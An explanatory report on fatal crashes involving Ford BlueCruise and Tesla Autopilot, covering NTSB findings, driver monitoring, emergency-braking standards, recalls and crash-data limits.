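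The Genesis probably delayed the Ford driver's view of the Elantra, though no record shows when it left the lane. If it left 3 seconds before the Ford would have reached the Elantra at 72 mph, the Ford was 97 m away. A driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds would then have hit the Elantra at about 42 mph. From the same distance at 45 mph, that driver would have stopped 38 m short. The lower speed would also have helped the car's own systems. Ford's cruise control is designed to ignore stationary vehicles only at high speed, and the NTSB concluded that the collision warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to help at 45 mph.

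The NTSB inferred that Ford's Intelligent cruise control, which follows posted limits, was off in Philadelphia because the car was going faster than 65 mph. The system allows at most 20 mph over the limit, which was 45 mph in that work zone. This assumes the camera read the 45 mph signs. The car's stored map still gave the limit as 55 mph, which would have allowed 75 mph. The NTSB thought the camera should have read the signs, which were clearly visible, but the car does not record the limit it detects. Either way, driving at 65 mph would have shortened the stopping distance only from 122 m to 104 m.

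### Probable causes

The NTSB gave the probable cause of the San Antonio crash as the Ford driver's failure to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation system. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. It listed as contributing factors that the Ford's systems could not detect and respond to the Honda and that the Honda was stopped in a travel lane, perhaps because its driver was drunk.

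In the Philadelphia crash, the agency concluded that the driver failed to respond because of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. It again linked the distraction to overreliance on the system, and also to misuse of it. It found that her speed contributed to the crash, as did Ford's poor integration of its speed-limiting feature with BlueCruise, which allowed her to drive that fast.

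Neither statement of cause includes driver monitoring, although three of the NTSB's findings concern weaknesses in Ford's monitoring. These positions are compatible because the records show that the system could classify both drivers as attentive while they were inattentive, but don't show that a better monitor would have made either driver respond.

### Working as designed

Ford replied that the investigation had found no defect or equipment failure. The record largely supports this if "defect" means a part or program that did not do what Ford intended. The NTSB found no pre-crash mechanical defect in either car. The one clear malfunction, the San Antonio module's failure to record, affected the investigation but not the crash.

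The cars followed their specifications at almost every step. The timer reset after a 0.2-second look. The software correctly detected where one driver's eyes were pointed. BlueCruise held the driver's chosen speed in a work zone where the lanes were still wide enough for hands-free driving. Emergency braking did not activate because the sensors did not reach the required confidence level.

Each of these choices is defensible if another part of the system covers its weakness. Ford can let the cruise control ignore stopped cars to avoid false alarms if the driver is watching for those cars, and it can rely on the driver if the monitor ensures that she is watching. But the monitor only required that the driver's eyes not point away from the windshield for 5 seconds at a time. Both drivers met that condition in their last seconds without attending to the road, so the monitor met its specification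 without ensuring the attention that the rest of the car relied on.

Something contributes to a crash if changing it would have made the crash less likely or less severe, even if it did not malfunction. By that standard, the lack of a lower speed cap in the work zone contributed to the Philadelphia crash, whether or not Ford's cap worked as its engineers intended.

Ford can reasonably argue that no design can make up for every choice a driver makes, and a drunk driver doing 72 mph in a 45 mph zone is dangerous in any car. The NTSB also praised some of BlueCruise's safeguards, and neither crash shows whether the driver would have done better without the system. But Ford could foresee that drivers would glance at a navigation screen or hold a phone in front of them, and it had already built a monitor to detect distraction.

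### The recommendations and what has followed

The NTSB issued six new recommendations on March 31, 2026: one to the Transportation Department, three to NHTSA, and two to Ford. It asked the Transportation Department for guidelines on designing partial automation, including which safety features must stay on while it is in use. It asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring, recording of what the automation was doing, and automatic notice to the manufacturer after a serious crash. It asked Ford to make the monitor count repeated short looks away and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and to change how BlueCruise works with emergency braking and speed limits.

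Some of these changes would have affected the two crashes more than others. Ford is to require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is, but it was already on in both cars and did not activate. Ford is also to choose safer margins by which Intelligent cruise control can exceed the speed limit. If that feature was off in Philadelphia, a smaller margin would have made no difference unless BlueCruise also required drivers to use it. The NTSB recommended that the Transportation Department's guidelines call for speed limiting to run together with partial automation, but guidelines do not bind carmakers.

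The agency also repeated its 2022 request that NHTSA require all new cars to detect alcohol impairment and prevent or limit driving when they do. Such a rule might have prevented the Philadelphia trip. NHTSA asked for public comments on the technology in January 2024 and received more than 18,000. It expected to finish analyzing them by November 2026 but had set no date for proposing a rule.

The NTSB asked Ford, NHTSA and the Transportation Department to reply by mid-July. It classified NHTSA's response on data recording as unacceptable on the day it made the recommendation, because NHTSA had not acted on similar requests since 2017 and had dropped a planned rule on the subject in 2025. The Transportation Department had published four versions of its automated-vehicle policy by then, all about Level 3 and above.

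NHTSA opened its own investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024, after the two crashes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in January 2025. The analysis covers about 129,000 Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024. Unlike the NTSB, NHTSA has to decide whether the system's limits amount to a safety defect, which under its 2016 guidance does not require a malfunction. A recall would reach Mach-Es already on the road, whereas both of the NTSB's recommendations to Ford cover only new vehicles.

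## Protection that does not depend on an attentive driver

In both BlueCruise crashes, the driver failed to act, and automatic emergency braking, the last protection left, was switched on but did not activate. This backup needs nothing from the driver, so its value depends on how often it works when the driver-assistance system has already missed something. Carmakers can also reduce the number of misses, for example by limiting speed or adding a different type of sensor.

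### Multiplying the layers

A simple model of the chain from error to crash multiplies three numbers:

crashes per mile = system misses per mile × share of misses the driver fails to correct × share of those the backup fails to stop

The table works it through with invented numbers.

| Case | System misses a hazard | Driver fails to correct | Backup fails to stop | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
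| Attentive driver | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1% | 50% | 1 per 2 million miles |
| Better system, less attentive driver | 1 per 100,000 miles | 10% | 50% | 1 per 2 million miles |
| The same with a better backup | 1 per 100,000 miles | 10% | 10% | 1 per 10 million miles |

In the second case, engineers have improved the system so that it makes a tenth as many misses, but the driver has come to trust it and fails to correct ten times the share of them, so the crash rate stays the same. Laboratory studies of complacency suggest that people check a reliable machine less, though they don't show whether this would cancel the improvement on real roads.

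Better emergency braking lowers the crash rate whether or not the driver is paying attention. It is also less likely to make drivers complacent, because it acts so rarely that most of them have little experience of relying on it.

### When the layers fail together

Multiplying the three numbers assumes that the layers fail independently, so that a scene the system misses is no harder than usual for the backup. But emergency braking often uses the same camera and radar as the system it backs up, so one weakness can make both fail. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

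Suppose that cruise control misses 5 stopped cars in every 100 and emergency braking also misses 5. Both functions miss about one car in 400 if the misses are unrelated, but one in 20 if they miss the same cars. Tests of each function alone would give the same scores in either case, so they cannot show how much protection emergency braking adds. A carmaker has to measure how often emergency braking works on the cars that cruise control missed.

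The NTSB thinks the Mach-E's late detection of the stopped Elantra in Philadelphia probably came from the radar alone, and that the software may not have treated a radar signal alone as enough reason for emergency braking. Both that restriction and the cruise control's rule of ignoring stationary vehicles at high speed came from concern about false alarms.

The driver can share the weakness too, since an unlit car at night is hard for a person to see. In another invented example, one miss in ten happens in a dark scene of this kind:

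| | Ordinary scenes | Dark scenes | All misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of system misses | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Driver fails to correct | 0.5% | 5.5% | 1% |
| Backup fails to stop | 45% | 95% | 50% |
| Both fail | 0.23% | 5.2% | 0.73% |

The driver and the backup have the same averages as in the first case of the earlier table, where multiplying them gave 0.5 percent. The true figure is 0.73 percent, or one crash per 1.4 million miles instead of one per 2 million. Dark scenes account for a tenth of the misses but 72 percent of the crashes, so a carmaker could prevent more crashes by improving both layers in those scenes than by raising either average.

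### Emergency braking at highway speed

Emergency braking needs less warning than cruise control because it brakes much harder. The NTSB assumes that the brakes take 0.2 seconds to build up and then slow the car at 1 g, which cars like the Mach-E can typically reach on dry, level roads. Under these assumptions, a car has to start braking 146 feet from a stopped vehicle to avoid it at 62 mph, and about 205 feet from it at 74 mph. The distance at 74 mph is roughly a third of what cruise control would need with the gentler braking assumed earlier.

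Ford did not expect emergency braking to activate even at these shorter distances in scenes like those in San Antonio and Philadelphia. It told the NTSB that high speed, a stationary target, nearby vehicles changing lanes and darkness together keep current radar and camera systems from reaching the confidence needed to brake. Most of these conditions were present in both crashes. Lowering the confidence threshold at the last moment would have done little in Philadelphia, where the car had to recognize the Elantra much sooner. If the Mach-E had braked at full force as soon as it registered the Elantra, 49 feet away, it would still have hit the Elantra at about 66 mph.

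Safety organizations had not tested for this when Ford built the cars. NHTSA's car-rating program and IIHS tested emergency braking for a stopped vehicle at up to 25 mph, and Euro NCAP at up to about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in all three programs. But a car at 72 mph has more than eight times the kinetic energy of one at 25 mph and needs about eight times the braking distance. IIHS raised its top test speed to 43 mph in 2025. Euro NCAP now also tests adaptive cruise control alone, at up to 130 km/h (81 mph), as the car approaches a stationary vehicle.

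Emergency braking can save lives even when it doesn't prevent the collision. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph that started braking 146 feet from a stopped vehicle would hit it at about 39 mph. The agency cites research by Doecke and colleagues (2020) that put the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76 percent at 74 mph and below 1 percent at 39 mph. The multiplication model counts a collision at either speed as a failure of the backup, so it understates the benefit of late braking.

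In Volvo's first track experiment, automatic braking worked as a backup, but the car was traveling at no more than 43 mph toward an obstacle the engineers had chosen.

### What FMVSS 127 requires

In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, a U.S. performance requirement for emergency braking in new passenger cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds. Most manufacturers have to comply by September 1, 2029, and small-volume manufacturers a year later, according to a law firm's review, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

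At speeds up to 62 mph, the standard requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, even a stationary one. Between 62 and 90 mph, emergency braking only has to activate, and the standard sets no minimum reduction in speed. A car that begins braking a moment before impact could meet that second requirement with little benefit to anyone. A system able to stop from 62 mph would probably also brake usefully at 74, but the NTSB calls the benefit at those higher speeds speculative.

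If the standard had applied to the Mach-E, it would have required the San Antonio car only to start braking before it hit the Honda. It would have required the same of the Philadelphia car at 72 mph, but if that car had been traveling at the work zone's 45 mph limit, it would have had to avoid the Elantra.

The NTSB concluded that the standard addresses the conditions of both crashes, including darkness, because the requirements also apply at night with low-beam headlights. Harris and colleagues mention darkness only for pedestrian detection. If their summary is more exact, the standard protects less against hitting an unlit car on a dark highway than the NTSB's conclusion implies.

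FMVSS 127 also doesn't require separate sensors. A carmaker can meet its performance standard with the camera and radar that the cruise control already uses, so some failures will still affect both cruise control and automatic emergency braking. Better detection would help both, though, and could let a carmaker relax a rule like Ford's 65 mph cutoff.

### The proposed delay

The standard has changed little since 2024, but its deadline may move. Carmakers petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the standard. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), issued that November, the agency clarified the warning signals, corrected a pedestrian test and denied the other requests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, sued in January 2025. The court has put the case on hold while the government reviews the rule.

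On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed giving most manufacturers until September 1, 2031, and small ones until September 2032, to comply with its automatic emergency braking mandate. The proposal has a 60-day comment period, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change, although the headline of the agency's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes it sound final. The proposal would also clarify the permitted variation in test speeds and add a check that the car detects a fault in its emergency braking and alerts the driver.

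NHTSA's reason is that the technology has improved less than it expected. In preliminary tests of 2025 models, emergency braking did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The agency also worries that manufacturers could not certify some vehicles and would have to stop selling them, according to *NHTSA*, a report in the truckers' magazine Land Line.

The industry group says that avoiding collisions from 62 mph is unrealistic and would make cars brake erratically, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. Unneeded braking is a real problem. Land Line reports that NHTSA has been investigating 18 complaints of Freightliner trucks braking for no reason, sometimes to a complete stop in a travel lane. But when NHTSA proposed the standard in 2023, it cited its own 2020 research as showing that testing at higher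 speeds was practicable.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary in a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The group pointed out that the government is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking. The comparison is imperfect because driverless cars usually carry more sensors than family cars.

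NHTSA has estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year once in effect, at an annual cost of $354 million. Delaying the whole schedule by two years would eventually result in about 720 more deaths, or fewer if carmakers improve their systems in the meantime.

NHTSA (2025) postponed the updated emergency-braking tests in its car-rating program from the 2026 to the 2027 model year, so buyers will also wait longer to compare cars on these tests.

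### Adding a different kind of sensor

A second type of sensor helps most when it fails in different conditions from the first, as radar and cameras partly do. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so it can record an object's shape at night, although fog scatters its beam.

How much an extra sensor helps depends on how the software combines the signals. Suppose that each sensor misses 10 percent of stopped cars, gives a false detection for 1 percent of harmless objects, and errs independently of the others:

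| Rule for braking | Stopped cars missed | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 10% | 1% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 19% | 0.01% |
| Two sensors, either is enough | 1% | 2% |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 2.8% | 0.03% |

Requiring two sensors to agree nearly doubles the misses compared with one sensor alone. The Mach-E's emergency braking worked somewhat like this because it needed both radar and camera data. A third sensor allows a majority rule that reduces both misses and false alarms. Real software weighs scores instead of counting votes, and real sensors share some weaknesses, so the gain would be smaller than in the table.

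Tesla may have internal evidence on what it lost by dropping radar. During NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving crashes in poor visibility, Tesla submitted a document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA (2026) wrote that it appeared particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and demanded the emails, test records and safety assessments behind it. The agency also asked for the distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and for any comparisons from before and after the 2021 switch. The title is suggestive, but alone it isn't evidence that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

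### Speeds the sensors can support

The distance at which the software can reliably recognize a stopped car sets the highest speed at which the car can stop for it. With a recognition distance R, a system delay t and a braking rate a, that speed is:

v = a × (√(t² + 2R/a) − t)

The table assumes a half-second delay and compares the firm braking of 3 m/s² assumed earlier for cruise control with hard braking of 7 m/s².

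| Recognition distance | Top speed with firm braking | Top speed with hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 39 mph | 57 mph |
| 100 m | 52 mph | 76 mph |
| 150 m | 64 mph | 95 mph |

A carmaker could use this calculation to set a maximum speed for assisted driving. It should use the distance the system achieves in its worst permitted conditions, such as an unlit car at night. The NTSB called the 113 mph limit of BlueCruise's hands-on mode "clearly excessive" and noted that it is well above the speeds FMVSS 127 covers.

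Active speed assistance adds a second control based on the posted speed limit. It either pushes back on the accelerator when the driver exceeds the limit or electronically prevents the car from going faster. It helps much less if drivers can leave it off or set a wide margin over the limit, as they could on the Mach-E.

Speed limits have the firmest physical basis of these measures, because a lower speed shortens the braking distance whether the driver, the cruise control or the emergency braking stops the car. They therefore help even when all three depend on the same view of the road. But drivers who want to go faster will take over by hand, and a car held to 55 mph in 75 mph traffic is itself a hazard.

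### Suitable roads and clear conditions

Restricting a system to certain roads eliminates some types of error. A system that works only on limited-access highways doesn't have to interpret red lights or left turns across traffic. Situations like these were involved in many of the incidents in NHTSA's traffic-violation investigation of Tesla. Geofencing enforces the restriction even if the driver doesn't know about it.

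Restricting a system to approved roads does not prevent the errors it makes on those roads. A stopped car can appear on any road, and both BlueCruise crashes happened on highways that Ford had approved for hands-free driving. Tesla takes the opposite approach. It has said publicly that Full Self-Driving "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions", a statement that NHTSA asked it to justify. A system without such limits depends more on the driver and the backup because its software encounters a greater variety of scenes.

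Conditions can change faster than a map is updated, so a car also needs to detect when its own view has deteriorated. Detecting this earlier gives an attentive driver more warning, but it protects a driver who ignores the warning only if the car also slows down. In fog that cuts the recognition distance from 100 m to 60 m, a car that can brake hard would have to slow from 76 to 57 mph to be able to stop in time.

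NHTSA asked Tesla whether its cars slow, brake or steer before Full Self-Driving disengages in poor visibility, and which conditions the system cannot recognize at all. The second answer matters more because the system cannot slow the car for fog it does not recognize.

### Releasing updates in stages

An over-the-air update can repair or introduce a fault across a whole fleet. Carmakers can limit the damage from a faulty update by sending new software to a small group of cars first, comparing its behavior with the old version, and widening the release only if no problems appear. If problems do appear, they can roll the cars back to the previous version.

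Suppose a carmaker has a million cars that each cover 30 assisted miles a day. It first sends an update to 1 percent of them, which together drive 300,000 assisted miles a day. If the update contains a fault that appears once per 100,000 miles, the fault will appear about three times a day in this group, and engineers can stop the release within days. If the carmaker sent the update to every car at once, the fault would appear about 300 times a day.

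The small group would take about 33 days on average to encounter a fault that appears once per 10 million miles. After a week with no trouble, the carmaker might widen the release and then have three cases a day. To be 95 percent confident that a fault occurs less than once per 2 million miles, the group would have to drive about 6 million miles without a case, which would take 20 days.

Releasing updates in stages therefore works well for frequent, obvious faults, such as the false braking in Tesla's FSD Beta 10.3, which a limited group of owners soon noticed. But if an update made a car slightly worse at recognizing stopped vehicles, owners would have no reason to report a problem until one of them came close to a crash.

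The carmaker also has to find out when something goes wrong. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted it. Neither crash involved an update, but a company that hears about fatal crashes this way could not count on catching a rare fault during a staged release.

Testing before release can catch some of these faults. Engineers call it a regression when something that worked in one version works worse in the next. Tesla's internal documents use regression as a measure of performance, and NHTSA has asked the company to define the measure and show how it has changed. The agency also wants the expected and actual reductions in crash rate for each relevant modification.

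### Keeping emergency braking on

Requiring emergency braking to stay on during assisted driving costs almost nothing, since the equipment is already in the car. In the model, switching it off raises the backup's failure rate from 50 to 100 percent and doubles the number of crashes. The NTSB objected that Ford let drivers remove this layer of protection when they may be paying less attention. The Mach-E's collision warning, by contrast, could not be turned off.

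The rule would prevent only crashes that emergency braking would have prevented had the driver not turned it off, but it would be inexpensive.

### Level 3: notice before the driver takes over

A Level 3 system, which monitors the road itself, has to detect when it is approaching its limits and request the driver to take over in time. UN Regulation No 157, UNECE's rule for Level 3 lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds after the request before the car begins to stop by itself, though a severe failure can shorten that time.

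Ten seconds' notice is well above the average takeover time of 2.8 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found in experiments at Level 3 and higher. It avoids much of the timing problem found at Level 2, where the driver may get no notice. Level 3 also removes the contradiction of giving drivers nothing to do while expecting them to concentrate, because they are allowed to read a message.

Advance warning to the driver works for limits the car can predict, such as the end of an approved highway, but not for a stopped car revealed by a lane change. At 75 mph, a car travels 335 m during a 10-second warning, more than twice the distance an alert driver needs to stop. A Level 3 system has to brake or steer for sudden hazards on its own, so it needs far better recognition than a Level 2 system.

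If a Level 3 system misses a stopped car, it has no reason to request a takeover, and the driver is allowed to look elsewhere, so the driver's failure rate is close to 100 percent. In the model, with a backup that fails half the time, the system can miss only one hazard per million miles to match the first case's one crash per 2 million miles. That miss rate is 100 times lower than the Level 2 system's in that case. Restricting Level 3 to particular highways, speeds and weather makes the target easier to reach.

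Level 3 systems still need a driver to take over at times, and some drivers will fall asleep or take much longer than average to respond. The car must therefore monitor whether the driver is awake and available, and be able to stop safely if not. Stopping brings back the danger of a stationary car in a live lane. Drivers who do respond may be out of practice, and may have to take over in conditions the system could not handle.

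A car may also offer Level 3 on one stretch of highway and Level 2 on the next. The steering and speed control can feel the same in both, but the driver is allowed to look away only in Level 3. If she misses the change to Level 2, she may keep reading her phone while the car relies on her to watch the road.

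## Whether recalls and stricter monitoring have reduced crashes

Most driver-assistance systems on the road are Level 2, and regulators have tried to make them safer mainly by getting drivers to watch the road. The largest test of that approach is Tesla's December 2023 recall, a software update that tightened the attention checks on about two million cars. If stricter monitoring prevents many crashes, the effect should be easier to find there than almost anywhere else.

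### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

The recall grew out of an investigation that NHTSA opened in August 2021 into 11 incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary first-responder vehicles. In June 2022, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002. The agency eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators examined 446 of these in detail, using in-car video, event data recorders and logs. For the other 510, which Tesla had reported between August 2022 and August 2023, they relied mostly on Tesla's written accounts, with video and logs for some.

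NHTSA set aside 489 crashes. Another vehicle was at fault in 165, there was too little evidence in 131, and 81 were unrelated or happened without Autopilot fully on. A further 75 involved the test version of Full Self-Driving, and 37 were classed as "other". The agency's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the remaining 467 into three types.

| Type of crash | Crashes | Share | Fatal crashes |
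|---|---|---|---|
| Car hit a vehicle, person or object ahead | 211 | 45% | 13 |
| Car left the road after losing grip, for example on a wet surface | 145 | 31% | 0 |
| Car left its lane after the driver unknowingly cancelled the steering | 111 | 24% | 0 |

An attention safeguard can help most to prevent collisions with something ahead, which caused all 14 deaths. When a car lost grip, it generally left its lane almost immediately, so even a watchful driver had little time to react. Crashes came nearly as fast when drivers cancelled the system without noticing. Of the 55 such cases that investigators studied in detail, 43 ended in a crash less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

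In 109 of the collisions with something ahead, investigators could measure from the records how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least 10 seconds in 19 crashes, 5 to 10 seconds in 40, 2 to 5 seconds in 42, and less than 2 seconds in eight. At 75 mph on a dry road, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react can stop in time if the hazard is visible at least 3.9 seconds before impact. An alert driver could therefore normally have stopped in the 59 crashes where the hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds.

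In 135 crashes with usable records, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78 percent steered that late or not at all. At least 60 percent of the drivers therefore neither braked nor steered before the last second.

These percentages leave out drivers who avoided a crash by braking in time, so they cannot show how often Autopilot drivers fail to respond. The visibility times are better evidence that drivers were inattentive, though an investigator who knows where the crash happened may overestimate how easy the hazard was to see. Better monitoring might not have prevented all 59 crashes, since some drivers in Volvo's track test crashed with their eyes on the road.

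In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. In North Carolina in March 2023, another Model Y seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver could have avoided the truck, and could have avoided the child or hit the child at a lower speed.

The drivers in these crashes had met Autopilot's attention requirements, but at that time a hand on the wheel was enough to meet them. In the BlueCruise crashes, the cars also classified both drivers as attentive shortly before impact, although the NTSB found that they were distracted.

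NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other carmakers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an industry outlier. Autopilot had a weak check on the driver's attention and few limits on where and how it could operate. It resisted a driver's attempts to steer and switched its steering off if the driver persisted, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested paused lane centering and then resumed it automatically. The agency thought Autopilot's design discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving and its name encouraged them to trust it too much.

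### What the update changed

Tesla met with NHTSA several times between October and December 2023 and then filed the recall, which covered 2,031,220 cars. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes.

| Problem | Change | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Driver cancels the steering without noticing | Optional setting that starts Autopilot with a single pull and, after an accidental override, cancels the cruise control as well, so the car slows noticeably | Off by default on cars already sold; the driver can change it, even while driving |
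| Driver uses Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls, such as stop signs | Autopilot still works there |
| Driver stops attending as soon as Autopilot starts | Closer monitoring just after it starts | Tesla later changed the sensitivity and time window of this check |
| Driver stops attending later | One-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs, depending on whether a cabin camera is available | Takes effect only after repeated lapses |
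| Driver misses the alerts | Larger text, placed higher on the center screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

Research on drivers supports some of these choices. Tesla owners in one study looked down more and took their hands off the wheel after Autopilot started, which is when the extra monitoring applies. The suspension is harsher than a lockout that ends with the trip, and one volunteer in the IIHS study was locked out 12 times under that milder penalty.

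In its filing, Tesla described automatic steering as designed for controlled-access highways, except in the version for city streets. The update left the feature available on other roads with more checks, so protection there still depended on the driver.

### Why NHTSA reopened the question

On April 25, 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation EA22-002 and opened a recall query, RQ24009, to assess whether the update was adequate. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), crashes had continued among cars with the update, and the agency's preliminary tests had raised concerns.

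In those tests, engineers covered the cabin camera and compared cars with and without the update. They found no difference in when the warnings began. This suggests that a driver who blocked the camera got warnings at about the same time as before the update, but it doesn't show how the update performed with the camera working.

There were 20 crashes in the four and a half months after the update began to reach cars, none with reported injuries. Nine were collisions with something ahead, six followed a loss of grip, and five happened after the steering assistance was cancelled without the driver noticing. In the last year that NHTSA analyzed before the recall, there were 216 crashes of these three types, or about 17 a month. The rate after the update was four or five a month, an apparent fall of about three-quarters.

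That comparison is unreliable. The later count was preliminary and included only cars that had the update installed when they crashed. The number of cars with the update started at zero and grew as Tesla sent out the software, and NHTSA did not yet know how many miles those cars had driven on Autopilot.

The mix of crashes doesn't depend on mileage, so it avoids some of these problems. If stricter monitoring mainly prevented collisions with something ahead, their share should have fallen. They made up 45 percent of the 20 crashes after the update, the same share as in the whole earlier series and higher than the 31 percent in the last year of that series. But with so few crashes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 68 percent, so the mix isn't real evidence against the update.

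When the agency's letter came out, Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies automated driving safety, said the recall had done little to solve Autopilot's problems and was an attempt to pacify NHTSA (Fortune, 2024). The covered-camera test and the optional setting support his criticism of the design, but neither shows how the design affected crashes.

Tesla had also released updates outside the recall, one to reduce crashes on wet roads and one to reduce high-speed collisions in turn-only lanes. NHTSA asked why these were not part of the remedy. They also complicate any comparison of crashes before and after the recall, since they could reduce crashes even if drivers were no more attentive.

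NHTSA asked Tesla for data that could settle much of this. It requested monthly mileage with and without Autopilot from January 2021 until the recall, and weekly mileage after that, with the Autopilot miles split between cars that had the update and cars that didn't. It also requested the number of hands-on-wheel warnings and the dates of every strike and suspension for each car. Tesla's first answer arrived on July 1, 2024, but NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) explains that there is no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it.

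By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 percent of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure counts every car with the software installed, even if the owner never turned on the optional setting. NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding on the update's effect or announced an end to its query.

### What "engaged" means in a crash report

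Much of the public evidence on these crashes comes from reports filed under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which was issued in June 2021 and revised in March 2025, according to NHTSA researcher Espeland (2026). The reports cover systems from Level 2 up. A system counts as engaged if it was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash.

The 30-second window keeps a crash in the data when the system shuts off, or the driver grabs the wheel, just before impact. Without it, a system that always shut off a second before a collision would have no recorded crashes. But 30 seconds is a long time on the road, about a kilometer of travel at 75 mph. The window therefore also includes crashes in which the driver switched the system off 20 seconds earlier and then made an ordinary mistake.

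"Engaged" therefore shows only that the system was on shortly before the crash, not that it was still on at impact, that it made an error, or that the driver was inattentive. Of the 510 Tesla reports that NHTSA reviewed from the order's data, it set aside 50 as unrelated or without full Autopilot engagement and 82 because another vehicle was at fault. It could not reach a conclusion about 65 more. Nearly four in ten reports thus gave no usable evidence about Autopilot.

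Manufacturers can withhold fields in their crash reports from the public as confidential business information, as Tesla did for the two Model 3s that other vehicles hit in traffic lanes in October 2025. Without the software version, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell whether a crashed car had the recall update, or which later update it had.

### Fairfield, Comma.ai and a Miami jury

In October 2026, a Tesla in Fairfield, California, drove at freeway speed through flares and cones that closed four lanes and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The 22-year-old driver told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*. At first glance, the crash seems to prove that the newer safeguards fail too.

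In mid-October the driver's account was still unconfirmed, and the California Highway Patrol had not released the car's model or software version, according to Digital Trends. He might have wanted to blame the car, although admitting he was asleep hardly helps him. If the car's logs confirm his account, it will matter how long he had been asleep. Letting him sleep for minutes would be a serious monitoring failure, but if he dozed off a few seconds before the closure, most warning sequences would not have had time to finish. Under the UNECE rule, which does not apply in the United States, a car may take up to 18 seconds to start stopping by itself.

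A second federal case involves equipment that owners add to their cars. Comma.ai sells a device that fits more than 325 car models and runs openpilot, open-source software that controls adaptive cruise control and lane centering. On September 21, 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of five crashes that killed three people and injured 11, according to Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026). In each crash, a car with the device failed to detect or respond to a stopped or slow vehicle in its lane. Over 30,000 vehicles have the device, according to TechRadar's *The NHTSA investigates Comma’s self-driving kit after a string of crashes*.

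The device has a camera that checks for distraction and drowsiness, so the case could become evidence on whether that kind of monitoring is enough. NHTSA first has to find out what software was running, because the code is open source and anyone can alter it, including the part that monitors the driver. In February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 using FrogPilot, a version of the software modified by outside developers, hit an empty police car parked in the left lane with its emergency lights on in Ascension Parish, Louisiana. Two people in the RAV4's back seat died. There is no public evidence yet on whether the monitoring was on, or worked, in any of the five crashes.

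Comma.ai warns on its website that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect its cruise control. The investigation is preliminary, and NHTSA has not said whether it considers the device defective. A recall would be harder to enforce than Tesla's because Comma.ai does not control the modified versions.

In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys when he bent down for his phone. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided the blame between McGee and Tesla, finding Tesla 33 percent responsible. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a summary of Electrek's reporting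 by the Chinese portal 凤凰网. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation. The plaintiffs say the jury heard enough evidence that the driver was misled about Autopilot and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). Tesla blames the driver's recklessness and in November was still asking the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

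### Why counts cannot rank carmakers

Tesla had filed 2,439 Level 2 crash reports under NHTSA's order by December 2025, about 85 percent of the total. That count alone doesn't show that Tesla's system is more dangerous, because it also depends on how many miles people drive with each system and how many crashes each company finds out about.

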